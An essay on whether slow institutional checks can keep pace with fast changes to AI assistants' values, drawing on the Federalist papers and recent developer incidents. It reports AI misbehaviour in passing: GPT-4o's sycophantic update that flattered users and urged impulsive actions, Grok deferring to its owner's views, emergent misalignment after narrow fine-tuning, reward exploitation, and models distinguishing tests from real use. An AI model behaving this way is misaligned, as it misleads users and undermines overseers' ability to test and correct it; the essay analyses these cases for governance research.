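# When AI systems change faster than the institutions that check them

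## Why do checks on power take time, and how would they apply to AI?

In constitutional theory, a check is one body's power to examine, delay, amend or stop what another body does. For example, a president can veto a bill, an upper house can send a measure back, and a court can strike down an order. Legislatures deliberate for weeks or months, and a lawsuit can run for years. By contrast, a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change what a widely used assistant favours, what it refuses and whom it obeys in days or even hours, and the new version can reach every user at about the same moment. Whether slow bodies can restrain such quick changes depends partly on why they are slow and on how much of the delay is useful.

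Some scholars define checks more strictly. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (Waldron, 2013) describes the principle of checks and balances as requiring one governmental body to agree to another's actions, which lets it veto them. The looser definition also includes bodies that can only examine or delay those actions. It suits AI better because many of the proposed powers over AI companies fall short of a veto.

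### What the delay is for

Institutions are slow partly because they have too many cases and too few clerks, a delay that is unintended and serves no purpose. The rest of the delay is useful. It gives people time to calm down, gives someone time to find out what a measure would do, and gives those it would affect a chance to object. Calming down may require little more than time, but finding out what a measure would do requires someone to investigate during the delay, and people can use the delay to object only if it is announced.

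The best-known argument for letting passions cool before acting comes from the *Federalist* essays, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 63*, Madison expected the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" to prevail eventually in any free government. But he worried that people driven by passion, tempted by some illicit advantage, or misled by those with something to gain might first demand a measure they would soon regret. A senate could then "suspend the blow" by delaying the measure until people were thinking clearly again. He pointed to Athens, which sentenced citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted to put up statues of them the next.

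Madison's argument for delay assumes only that the public would agree with the senators once it had calmed down, so the senators need not be wiser than the public. Time alone can cool a passion, but someone has to use the delay to expose a lie. Madison also wrote that people spread across a large country are harder to inflame than those in a crowded district, but that they stay misled for longer once self-interested men have deceived them.

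In a letter to Madison of 20 December 1787, Thomas Jefferson called the instability of the laws "an immense evil" and proposed that constitutions require twelve months between engrossing a bill (writing out its final text) and passing it.

Some bodies should act quickly, though. In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton wanted an executive capable of "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch", which he thought one person supplied better than a committee, and a numerous legislature suited to deliberation. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties sometimes block good plans but also make people think more carefully and restrain the majority. He thought the same quarrels in an executive did only damage, above all in war. He also argued that the public cannot tell whom to punish when a council shares a decision, but can watch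 a single executive and remove him.

The president's veto is a check of this sort on the legislature. Hamilton, in *The Federalist 73*, justified it mainly as self-defence against a legislature that might strip the presidency of its powers, but also as protection against bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". He argued that the more often people examine a measure, and the more their situations differ, the less likely it is that the same error or interest will sway them all. This argument, he said, did not depend on the president being wiser than the legislature. If each of three reviewers would miss a certain flaw one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in 1 case in 125. If they share an employer and a blind spot, the figure rises back towards one in five, and adding a fourth reviewer from the same office would cause delay while doing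 very little to reduce it.

Hamilton also observed that people often drop a bad plan before anyone has to veto it, because they know that someone they cannot control may block it. This deterrent depends on timing, a point he did not need to spell out in full. A veto stops a law before it takes effect, so the planner gains nothing. A ruling that comes after the planner has already benefited deters much less, unless it carries a heavy penalty.

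Hamilton conceded that a veto would sometimes kill good laws. He accepted this because he considered changeable laws the greatest blemish of American government, and thought an institution that kept things as they were would more often help than hurt. His argument applies poorly to AI, because the update that a reviewer holds up may fix a fault that is hurting users now, and the delay would then prolong the harm.

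Judges use delay to gather information. Allensworth's *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty* describes how the US Supreme Court may decline to change a rule when it first hears a scientific argument, then change the rule later because of the same argument. In the meantime, other scientists have had a chance to challenge the argument, which judges without scientific training are poorly placed to do. Fagan and Khan describe a model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing with time, and its immediate benefits are small. The model also implies that waiting is a poor choice when the harm has already begun and nobody expects to learn more.

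Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, group such restrictions together as timing rules. These are common in legislatures and constitutions, and include waiting periods, deadlines and sunset clauses (provisions that end a rule or a power on a set date unless someone renews it). The date of a law determines who gets its benefits early and who bears its burdens, so whoever controls the timing also controls how these are distributed. Gersen and Posner argue that timing rules do and should reduce agency problems, which arise when a person who acts for others pursues his own ends. For example, a legislator who owes a donor a favour would like the vote to come before anyone has read the bill, and a compulsory waiting period prevents this. They also argue that timing rules correct errors of deliberation, of which Madison's Athenians are an extreme case.

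However, The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) recalls an argument by Matt McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that delay is built into the regulatory process on purpose, partly because legislators asked for it. Legislators may want time for the public to be heard or for themselves to put pressure on the agency, so it matters who wanted a given waiting period.

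### Governing in distinct stages

Waldron makes the fullest argument for giving affected people time. He sets checks aside and considers the separation of powers in a narrow sense, the idea that making law, judging cases and carrying out decisions are different kinds of work. He argues that this difference would matter even if no branch could restrain another.

Waldron borrows a story from the jurist A. V. Dicey. A nobleman's servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and beat him while their master watched. When Voltaire complained, he was sent to the Bastille. Waldron says that even if Voltaire had deserved a beating, we would want a statute, passed well beforehand, that prohibited what he did and set the punishment. We would also want a hearing where he could face his accusers, a formal decision on how and when to carry out the sentence, and time for an appeal. Waldron counts ten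 steps between the first proposal of a policy and the enforcement of a court's order. Between the steps, people learn the new rule and arrange their lives around it, and agencies work out how to inspect and enforce. Even a ruler with a democratic mandate has to follow these steps. They are meant to channel power more than to reduce it, and to give Voltaire, or anyone else, several chances to be heard.

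An AI update can combine all these steps. The developer decides on a new rule of conduct, builds it into the assistant and releases the update, and a user may first learn of the rule when the assistant applies it to her.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whose critique Waldron answers, think the separation of powers is in its "enfeebled old age". Their view is part of a wider argument that speed favours executives, and they see no point in mourning an arrangement that modern government can no longer have. Waldron grants that the principle may be obsolete but maintains that the dangers it was meant to prevent remain, whether or not anyone can still apply the remedy. His defence is modest, since it identifies what a faster system gives up but leaves to others the harder question of whether any of it can be kept.

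### How an AI system gets its values

An assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. This main stage of training gives the model most of its knowledge and fluency, but does not yet make it behave consistently as an assistant. The developer then shapes its conduct and values through further training, called post-training.

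In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the sort they prefer. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, point out that the values then stay implicit in thousands of comparisons, along with the biases of whoever made them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, starts from a written text. The model answers a question, then criticises and revises its answer against an excerpt from the text, and the developer trains it on the revised answers. In a later stage, the text replaces human preference labels as the basis for rewarding some answers over others.

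A value document is a developer's published statement of how its AI should behave. The two best-known are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), these documents contain objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways of settling conflicts between them, as well as character traits such as curiosity and honesty. Both developers rank those who may instruct the model. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) gives Anthropic's order as the company first, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users.

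A developer can also change a model's behavior more quickly, without retraining, by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The new wording applies to conversations that begin after the edit.

A value change, then, is any change to an AI system that alters what it favours, what it refuses or whom it obeys, by whatever technical means. A check therefore has to cover more than the developer's value document, because different training examples or a new line in the system prompt could shift the assistant's conduct while the document stays the same. Training may also fail to produce what the document describes. Beltoft and colleagues openly set this problem aside and assume that a model can learn to follow a text, although they cite work on models that exploit flaws in their reward signal and on tampered training data. A real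 reviewer could not assume this and would have to test the model itself.

Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules makes more work for an outsider checking its AI, because it is harder to foresee from the constitution's text alone what a revision will do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes the constitution's reasoning that rules are predictable but work badly in unforeseen situations, while judgement adapts. Relying on judgement may well make for a better assistant.

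### Drafting, reviewing and judging

The simplest way to divide authority over these values would be to give three bodies separate jobs. One would draft the value document and its amendments. Another would review each proposed change, both in the text and in the model's tested behaviour, and could delay it or send it back. The third, a court or tribunal, would hear people who say the assistant wronged them and decide whether it followed the rules.

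Waldron traces the case for separating powers to John Locke, who thought that lawmakers would write milder laws if they had to live under them, but that this safeguard fails if they also control enforcement, since they can then exempt themselves. Hamilton had a more practical reason for keeping reviewers and judges apart. New York had a council that included judges and could object to bills. Hamilton preferred to leave the judges out because a judge who has already given an opinion on a bill may be biased when a case about it comes to court.

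According to Abiri, Anthropic currently decides the content of Claude's constitution. He describes the 79-page text, published in January 2026, as the most sophisticated document of its kind, but faults it for treating openness as a substitute for authority granted by the public. Anthropic also decides which models the constitution covers. It applies to the company's general-access models, but some specialised models fall partly outside it; Abiri cites the company's statement to *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily train on the same text. Locke worried about lawmakers who exempt themselves from their own laws. Exempting certain products is different, but in both cases whoever writes the rule also decides where it applies.

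In Abiri's other example, a contract restrained power during a dispute. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that the limits Anthropic was defending were contract terms and that the constitution played no part.

The public has contributed to drafting, but only by invitation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the public's text overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. OpenAI went further. According to *Positive Alignment*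 (2026), the company surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec where opinion and policy diverged, but rejected some proposals as too risky. Both exercises show that consultation is feasible, but the people consulted had no power to block the companies' decisions.

Outside review of AI exists only partly. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to evaluate AI systems, mostly for dangerous capabilities and failures, but neither can veto a change in what an assistant favours. Courts can apply general law on contracts, negligence or data protection to developers. A tribunal that interprets an assistant's principles case by case is still a proposal. Abiri lists it as one of several possible forms of public authority, along with public participation in drafting the principles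 and a legal duty to train powerful models on the resulting text. He calls the choice among them "genuinely unsettled".

Beltoft and colleagues have worked out one design in more detail, for national models of the kind that Denmark might build. A deliberative body would maintain the model's constitution and revisit disputed parts at scheduled reviews. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and print minority wordings beside the main one so that later readers could see whether the same group kept losing. In a computer simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the body's seats went to members acting in good faith. The simulation tested hostile submissions from outside the body, so it provides little evidence that the design would withstand a government or company filling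 the seats with its own people.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader scheme of checks and balances among four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and the AI systems themselves. It is a conceptual framework and does not create a body to hear cases.

Waldron accepts lawmaking inside the executive branch, as long as the people and procedures involved stay distinct from those that enforce and adjudicate. By analogy, a developer could bring some order to its decisions by setting up separate drafting, review and appeals teams. These teams would not be a check in Hamilton's sense, because the same chief executive could overrule all three and they would all face the same commercial pressure at the same time.

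### Late for an act, or late for a technology

A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), following earlier legal scholarship, defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It usually appears together with the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows what effects it will have, but by the time those effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change easily. *The Moral Check* (2026) extends the idea of the pacing problem from law to ethics, describing algorithms that move faster than moral deliberation within engineering teams.

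The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force. Some rules, for example, apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve capability by using more computing power when the model answers, which such a threshold does not measure. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly complain that regulators focus on deployment and monitoring, by which point design choices have already spread through the system and are hard to undo.

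Tempo mismatch is a narrower problem, a difference in speed that lets an action take effect, or be replaced, before the body meant to check it can act. The pacing problem concerns the state of the law, while tempo mismatch concerns one act and one check, and either can occur alone. When no statute covers the conduct, even a court able to issue an order within the hour cannot help, so there is a pacing problem without a tempo mismatch. When the statute is clear and up to date and the tribunal is competent and willing, the judgment may still arrive after the conduct it forbids is over. Better drafting solves the pacing problem but not the tempo mismatch.

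*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, comes closest to joining the two ideas. It divides the general lag into delays in observing a change, in institutions' response, and in adjusting to who gains and who loses. It proposes measures for each, including "institutional response time". The corresponding measure for a single check is its latency, the time from when a change takes effect to when it is effectively corrected, including notice, deliberation and enforcement. If nobody brings a case for a year, the latency is more than a year even if the court decides in a week.

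### An invented example

The following example is invented and uses round numbers for simplicity. A developer updates its assistant every 14 days, and the assistant holds 100 million conversations a day. One update, perhaps intended as a courtesy, makes the assistant defer more to public officials' requests. Most conversations are unaffected, but the change does harm in 1 of every 10,000. For example, the secretary of a tenants' association pastes in a letter from a town official who wants the names of all its members, and asks whether she must comply. The new version helps her compile the list, whereas the earlier one would have told her to ask for the legal basis of the demand.

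At that rate, the update causes 10,000 harmful conversations a day. The fault is also hard for any one user to notice, because a person who talks to the assistant ten times a day would encounter it, on average, once in 1,000 days.

Suppose a tribunal has jurisdiction, a clear rule against such deference and the power to order the developer to undo the change. It has no pacing problem, but it needs 180 days to rule. Even if a complaint arrives on the day the change takes effect, a developer that updates its system every 14 days will have released twelve more updates before the ruling. Any of the twelve may have removed the deference, kept it or made it worse, and the version in the complaint will have been out of use since day 14.

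## How fast can an AI system's values be changed and spread?

Real developers sometimes update their models as often as the fortnightly schedule in that example. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to ChatGPT and its models, record the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and an adjustment to its tone on 16 March. Counting those two, OpenAI changed the manner of ChatGPT's everyday models four times in under eight weeks. Most of these changes concerned style and were hardly value changes. The 3 March release came closer to a value change, because OpenAI said it reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, which affects how readily the model helps.

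A developer has four main ways to change how a deployed system behaves. The times below are rough because developers publish release dates but rarely say how long the work took.

| Method | Time needed | Who can order it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | Staff with access to the prompt; businesses, for their own products | Only the changed answers, unless the developer publishes the prompt |
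| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Hours to days, plus testing | The developer; customers with fine-tuning access; anyone who holds a copy of the model | The changed answers, but seldom the training data |
| Full round of post-training | Weeks to months | The developer's research and product teams | Usually a release note, sometimes a vague one |
| New base model | Months | The developer's leadership, because of the cost | A public launch, often with a report on safety tests |

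### Editing the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it takes little longer than typing the new words and sending them to the company's servers. At about 3:15 a.m. one day in mid-May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new wording directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

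xAI said that the change was unauthorised and broke its own policies. It already had a code review process for prompt changes, in which colleagues look at a change before it goes live, but whoever made this one got round it. By Thursday 15 May the company had reversed the change and published its explanation. It also promised further checks on employees, and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.

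Two months later xAI had another failure, this time without any unauthorised edit. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, it updated code that fed into the Grok bot on X. The update restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, and these changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, staff noticed undesired responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, which would have been at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Publishing the prompts could have warned outsiders only if the published text included the restored instructions and someone read it that night.

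Prompt edits can also repair a fault quickly. When people asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its opinion on a subject, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched for Musk's posts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 15 July that xAI had changed the system prompt in response to criticism. On this account, the deference came from the model's own inference, and xAI could correct it without retraining. A rule delaying every prompt change by a month would have prolonged this fault too.

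OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Anyone who cannot read those messages has to trust OpenAI to keep this commitment.

Some other controls work about as fast. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router, software that decides during a conversation which model should answer. It said the router was sending exchanges with signs of acute distress to models better suited to handle them. The company could change the answers people get by editing the router's rules, without modifying any model.

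A fault in a setting that takes minutes to change can still last for weeks if nobody notices it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on the Light and Standard settings and mistakenly shortened it on the longer Extended setting too. It restored Extended on 4 February. The mistake reduced quality rather than changing values, but it lasted 25 days even though users had chosen Extended with thinking time in mind and OpenAI knew exactly what it had meant to change.

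### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model without telling anybody, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to customise a model on their own machines.

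Fine-tuning may also change a model much more than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that behaves differently from how its developers or users want.

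In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why narrow fine-tuning does broad but uneven damage, so that a model answers some test questions much worse than others. In one experiment, they repeated the same fine-tuning with different learning schedules, which set how strongly the model adjusts at each point in training, to see whether it could learn the task equally well with less harm elsewhere. They found no strong example. The experiment covered only one task, so others might turn out differently. Still, a reviewer could not conclude from good results on the narrow task that the model's other behavior was intact.

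They also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Activations from before the fine-tuning could predict how well the model would answer particular questions afterwards. If the result holds more widely, a reviewer might be able to work out in advance which questions to test, but she would need access to the model's internals as well as its answers. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in overlapping directions for the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why training on one subject affects answers about others.

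OpenAI saw a smaller side effect in June 2025, when it released a version of its o4-mini model intended to improve the length of responses. Less than a week later, automated monitoring that tracked content flags detected an increase, and the company began to withdraw the new version. OpenAI did not say how it had made the change, but a developer adjusting response length would not ordinarily expect more content flags.

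### A full round of post-training

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a large accidental change, because OpenAI described both the training and the decision to release it. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

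In post-training, OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers more prompts, reward signals score its answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects the finished model's character.

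In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to improve memory and use fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Reviewing each change separately could therefore have let a bad update through.

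Before release, the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and company researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

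The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and the developers had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on that measure. Hamilton's argument for several reviewers depends on their making different mistakes, but here the training and one of the main tests shared a bias.

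The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about five days after the release began, and the partial remedy came after about three.

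OpenAI corrected the model in five days, which is fast for any institution that checks power. It could move that quickly because it wanted to fix the problem and could see how people were using the model, admit the fault and replace the product without asking anyone's permission. The case doesn't show how quickly an outside body could have forced the same correction on a company that liked the change.

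The update was hard for outsiders to recognise at first. OpenAI's release note of 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The company later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effects to be small. OpenAI had been franker in August 2024, when it said that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o but that it could not yet tell them exactly how the responses differed, because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

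After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch, even when other measures looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce subtle changes as well as large ones. These reforms are sensible, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI can abandon them on its own.

Large rounds of post-training happen much less often than prompt edits. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. Each update combined many smaller adjustments. The ten weeks may include gathering data, testing and waiting for a convenient time to launch, so they do not measure how long the training takes.

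### Building a new base model

To build a new base model, the developer must repeat the main stage of training and then the post-training. This gives the developer the most freedom to change the system, but also the most ways to alter its values unintentionally. It is the slowest of the four methods and the easiest to notice, since companies advertise new models.

Release dates give only a rough idea of the pace of change. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol four months later, on 9 July. But a company may work on several models at once, so each may have taken much longer than four months to develop. An outsider also can't tell from a version number whether the developer built a new base model or retrained an old one. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name.

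An institution that needs several months to examine a system has a better chance of keeping up with changes on this scale than with a new prompt. But it can stop a launch only if it learns about the model beforehand.

### How far a change spreads

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update in spring 2025. OpenAI did not say how many of them encountered the faulty version. On a service of that size, a fault that harmed one in every 10,000 users in a week would harm 50,000 people.

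Developers can also move users to another model without the users doing anything. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Someone who had spent weeks discussing a divorce with GPT-5.1 could open the same conversation the next day and get advice from a newer model.

A change does not always reach everyone at once. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only on certain paid plans. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through its API, so businesses that had built products on GPT-4o could keep using it for a time. Other updates, such as the one to GPT-5.2 Instant that month, reached ChatGPT and the API together.

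Different groups of users can receive different behaviour under the same model name. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and people on the free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements. On the Plus and Pro plans, the update applied only to the model that ChatGPT can switch to after someone reaches the GPT-6 message limit. An inspector who tested a Plus account without reaching that limit would have seen no change.

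### Do the value documents keep up?

Anthropic and OpenAI revise their value documents at very different rates. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). It replaced the first partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Several generations of Claude were released in the 32 months between the two.

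OpenAI has revised its Model Spec more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company published the first version in May 2024 and a much longer, 63-page version in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it would no longer write a blog post for every revision, but would put the latest text on a dedicated website. Its release notes list further revisions on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported another on 29 October 2026. These five revisions came 45, 52, 243 and 72 days apart.

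Some of the revisions concern whom the model obeys. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the document's highest level of authority "Root" and placed it above "System", which had previously ranked equally, to make clear which rules nobody could override in a conversation. In the same revision it added a principle that a model acting on a user's behalf should limit and disclose side effects, such as irreversible actions.

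OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. It also moved the principle of controlling side effects to the user level, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the principle had been at the root level, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. He regretted the change but found the document similar overall to its predecessor, and he cites an AI model's assessment that the move made no practical difference. People outside OpenAI could at least compare the two texts and argue about the change, which they could not do with two versions of GPT-4o's reward signals.

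A model's behaviour can change while the document describing its intended behaviour stays the same. The February 2025 Model Spec said that the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, without amending that text. OpenAI also launched several models and adjusted the tone and helpfulness of others during the 243 days between the Spec's revisions of December 2025 and August 2026. Some of those updates may have brought the models closer to the existing text, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a model has departed from the Spec.

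Training can also change a model before the published text changes. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise and respond better to people in distress. On 27 October, 24 days later, it expanded the Model Spec's mental health guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section on emotional reliance. Staff may have already agreed on the plans described in the new wording, but OpenAI published it after the related update had begun to reach users.

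The text can also change before the behaviour does. When OpenAI published the October 2026 revision, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead. The process for amending this public description of the model's values is fairly deliberate, since anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment and people from a broad range of departments approve the final version. But a body that reviewed only amendments to such documents would have missed the GPT-4o update and xAI's two accidents, because none of them involved one.

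Anthropic gives its constitution a stronger formal position. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and says the company aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. To check this, a reviewer would want to see the other guidance too.

### Training often misses its target

Developers cannot make a model adopt a value just by writing it down. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs may not always match the document's ideals. According to OpenAI, training may lag behind a new version of the written values or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and no set of exercises covers every situation that users will create. OpenAI adds that a model may produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently when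 circumstances change.

OpenAI has tried to measure the gap. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, a business has told the model to reply with only a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model should write one, because the business's instruction has priority. An automated grader scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

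| Model | Responses that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model failed on about 66 of the 596 conversations. Newer models generally did better than GPT-4o, perhaps partly because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules in the test. The small drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is weak evidence of decline, because the chance error on each figure is more than one percentage point with this many conversations.

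A more awkward weakness of the test is that its grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe had people check the grading instructions against sample answers, which should catch some errors but may not remove a model's preference for its own style. They also warn that the percentages do not reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. Most of the conversations were simple and everyday, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone trying to trick it.

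These failures suggest that a developer can't install any value it likes within days. For example, a company that wanted its assistant to defer to officials might find after weeks of training that the model deferred in the training examples but not in real conversations, or that it had also become less honest. The company would then need to do more training and testing, which would give people more time to object. A short instruction in the system prompt would be quicker to try, but the model might follow it clumsily or in the wrong situations.

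Training mistakes can change an AI system's values, and these accidental changes can reach users as quickly as deliberate ones. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o encourage people's anger, but the version that did so reached users on the same two-day schedule as the company's intended improvements.

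## Which institutions respond in time, and who gains when others do not?

OpenAI took about five days to withdraw a GPT-4o update it regretted. An outside body would have taken longer because it has to go through steps the company could skip. It has to learn of the change, someone with the right to complain has to do so, the body has to reach a decision, and the developer has to carry it out. The latency of a check is the sum of these four delays (notice, standing, deliberation and enforcement), less any overlap.

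A reform that speeds up only one stage of the response may achieve little. Suppose a faulty update harms users for 180 days: 90 before anyone notices, 30 while a user with standing finds a lawyer, 50 while a tribunal decides, and 10 while the developer complies. Halving the tribunal's time would cut the total only to 155 days, while monitoring that revealed the fault in 10 days would cut it to 100.

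### Where the time goes

Harms take longest to notice when they are thinly spread or look like ordinary bad answers. Policymakers face a larger version of this problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report*. Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing before release could give earlier warning, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

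Standing is the right to bring a case. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. The secretary of the tenants' association in the earlier example might have standing if she ever found out that an update had changed the advice she got. A researcher who discovered the same change by testing the assistant probably would not. A regulator doesn't need an injury, but it needs a statute that gives it authority over the conduct. A legislative committee can investigate almost anything, but its inquiry cannot by itself make a company undo an update.

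Deliberation time varies the most, from days for an urgent court order to years for a statute. Enforcement can be very quick if the developer cooperates, since it already has the earlier version of the model and can redeploy it. A developer that resists can appeal, and a judge may suspend the order in the meantime. The developer can also claim to have complied when it has only changed the model's answers to the examples in the complaint, and the court would then need someone who can test the model.

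The European Union's AI Act shows how long a legislature can take to create a check. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026, 63 months after it proposed the law. In that time, a developer could have changed a model's personality some 27 times at the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, one major update about every ten weeks.

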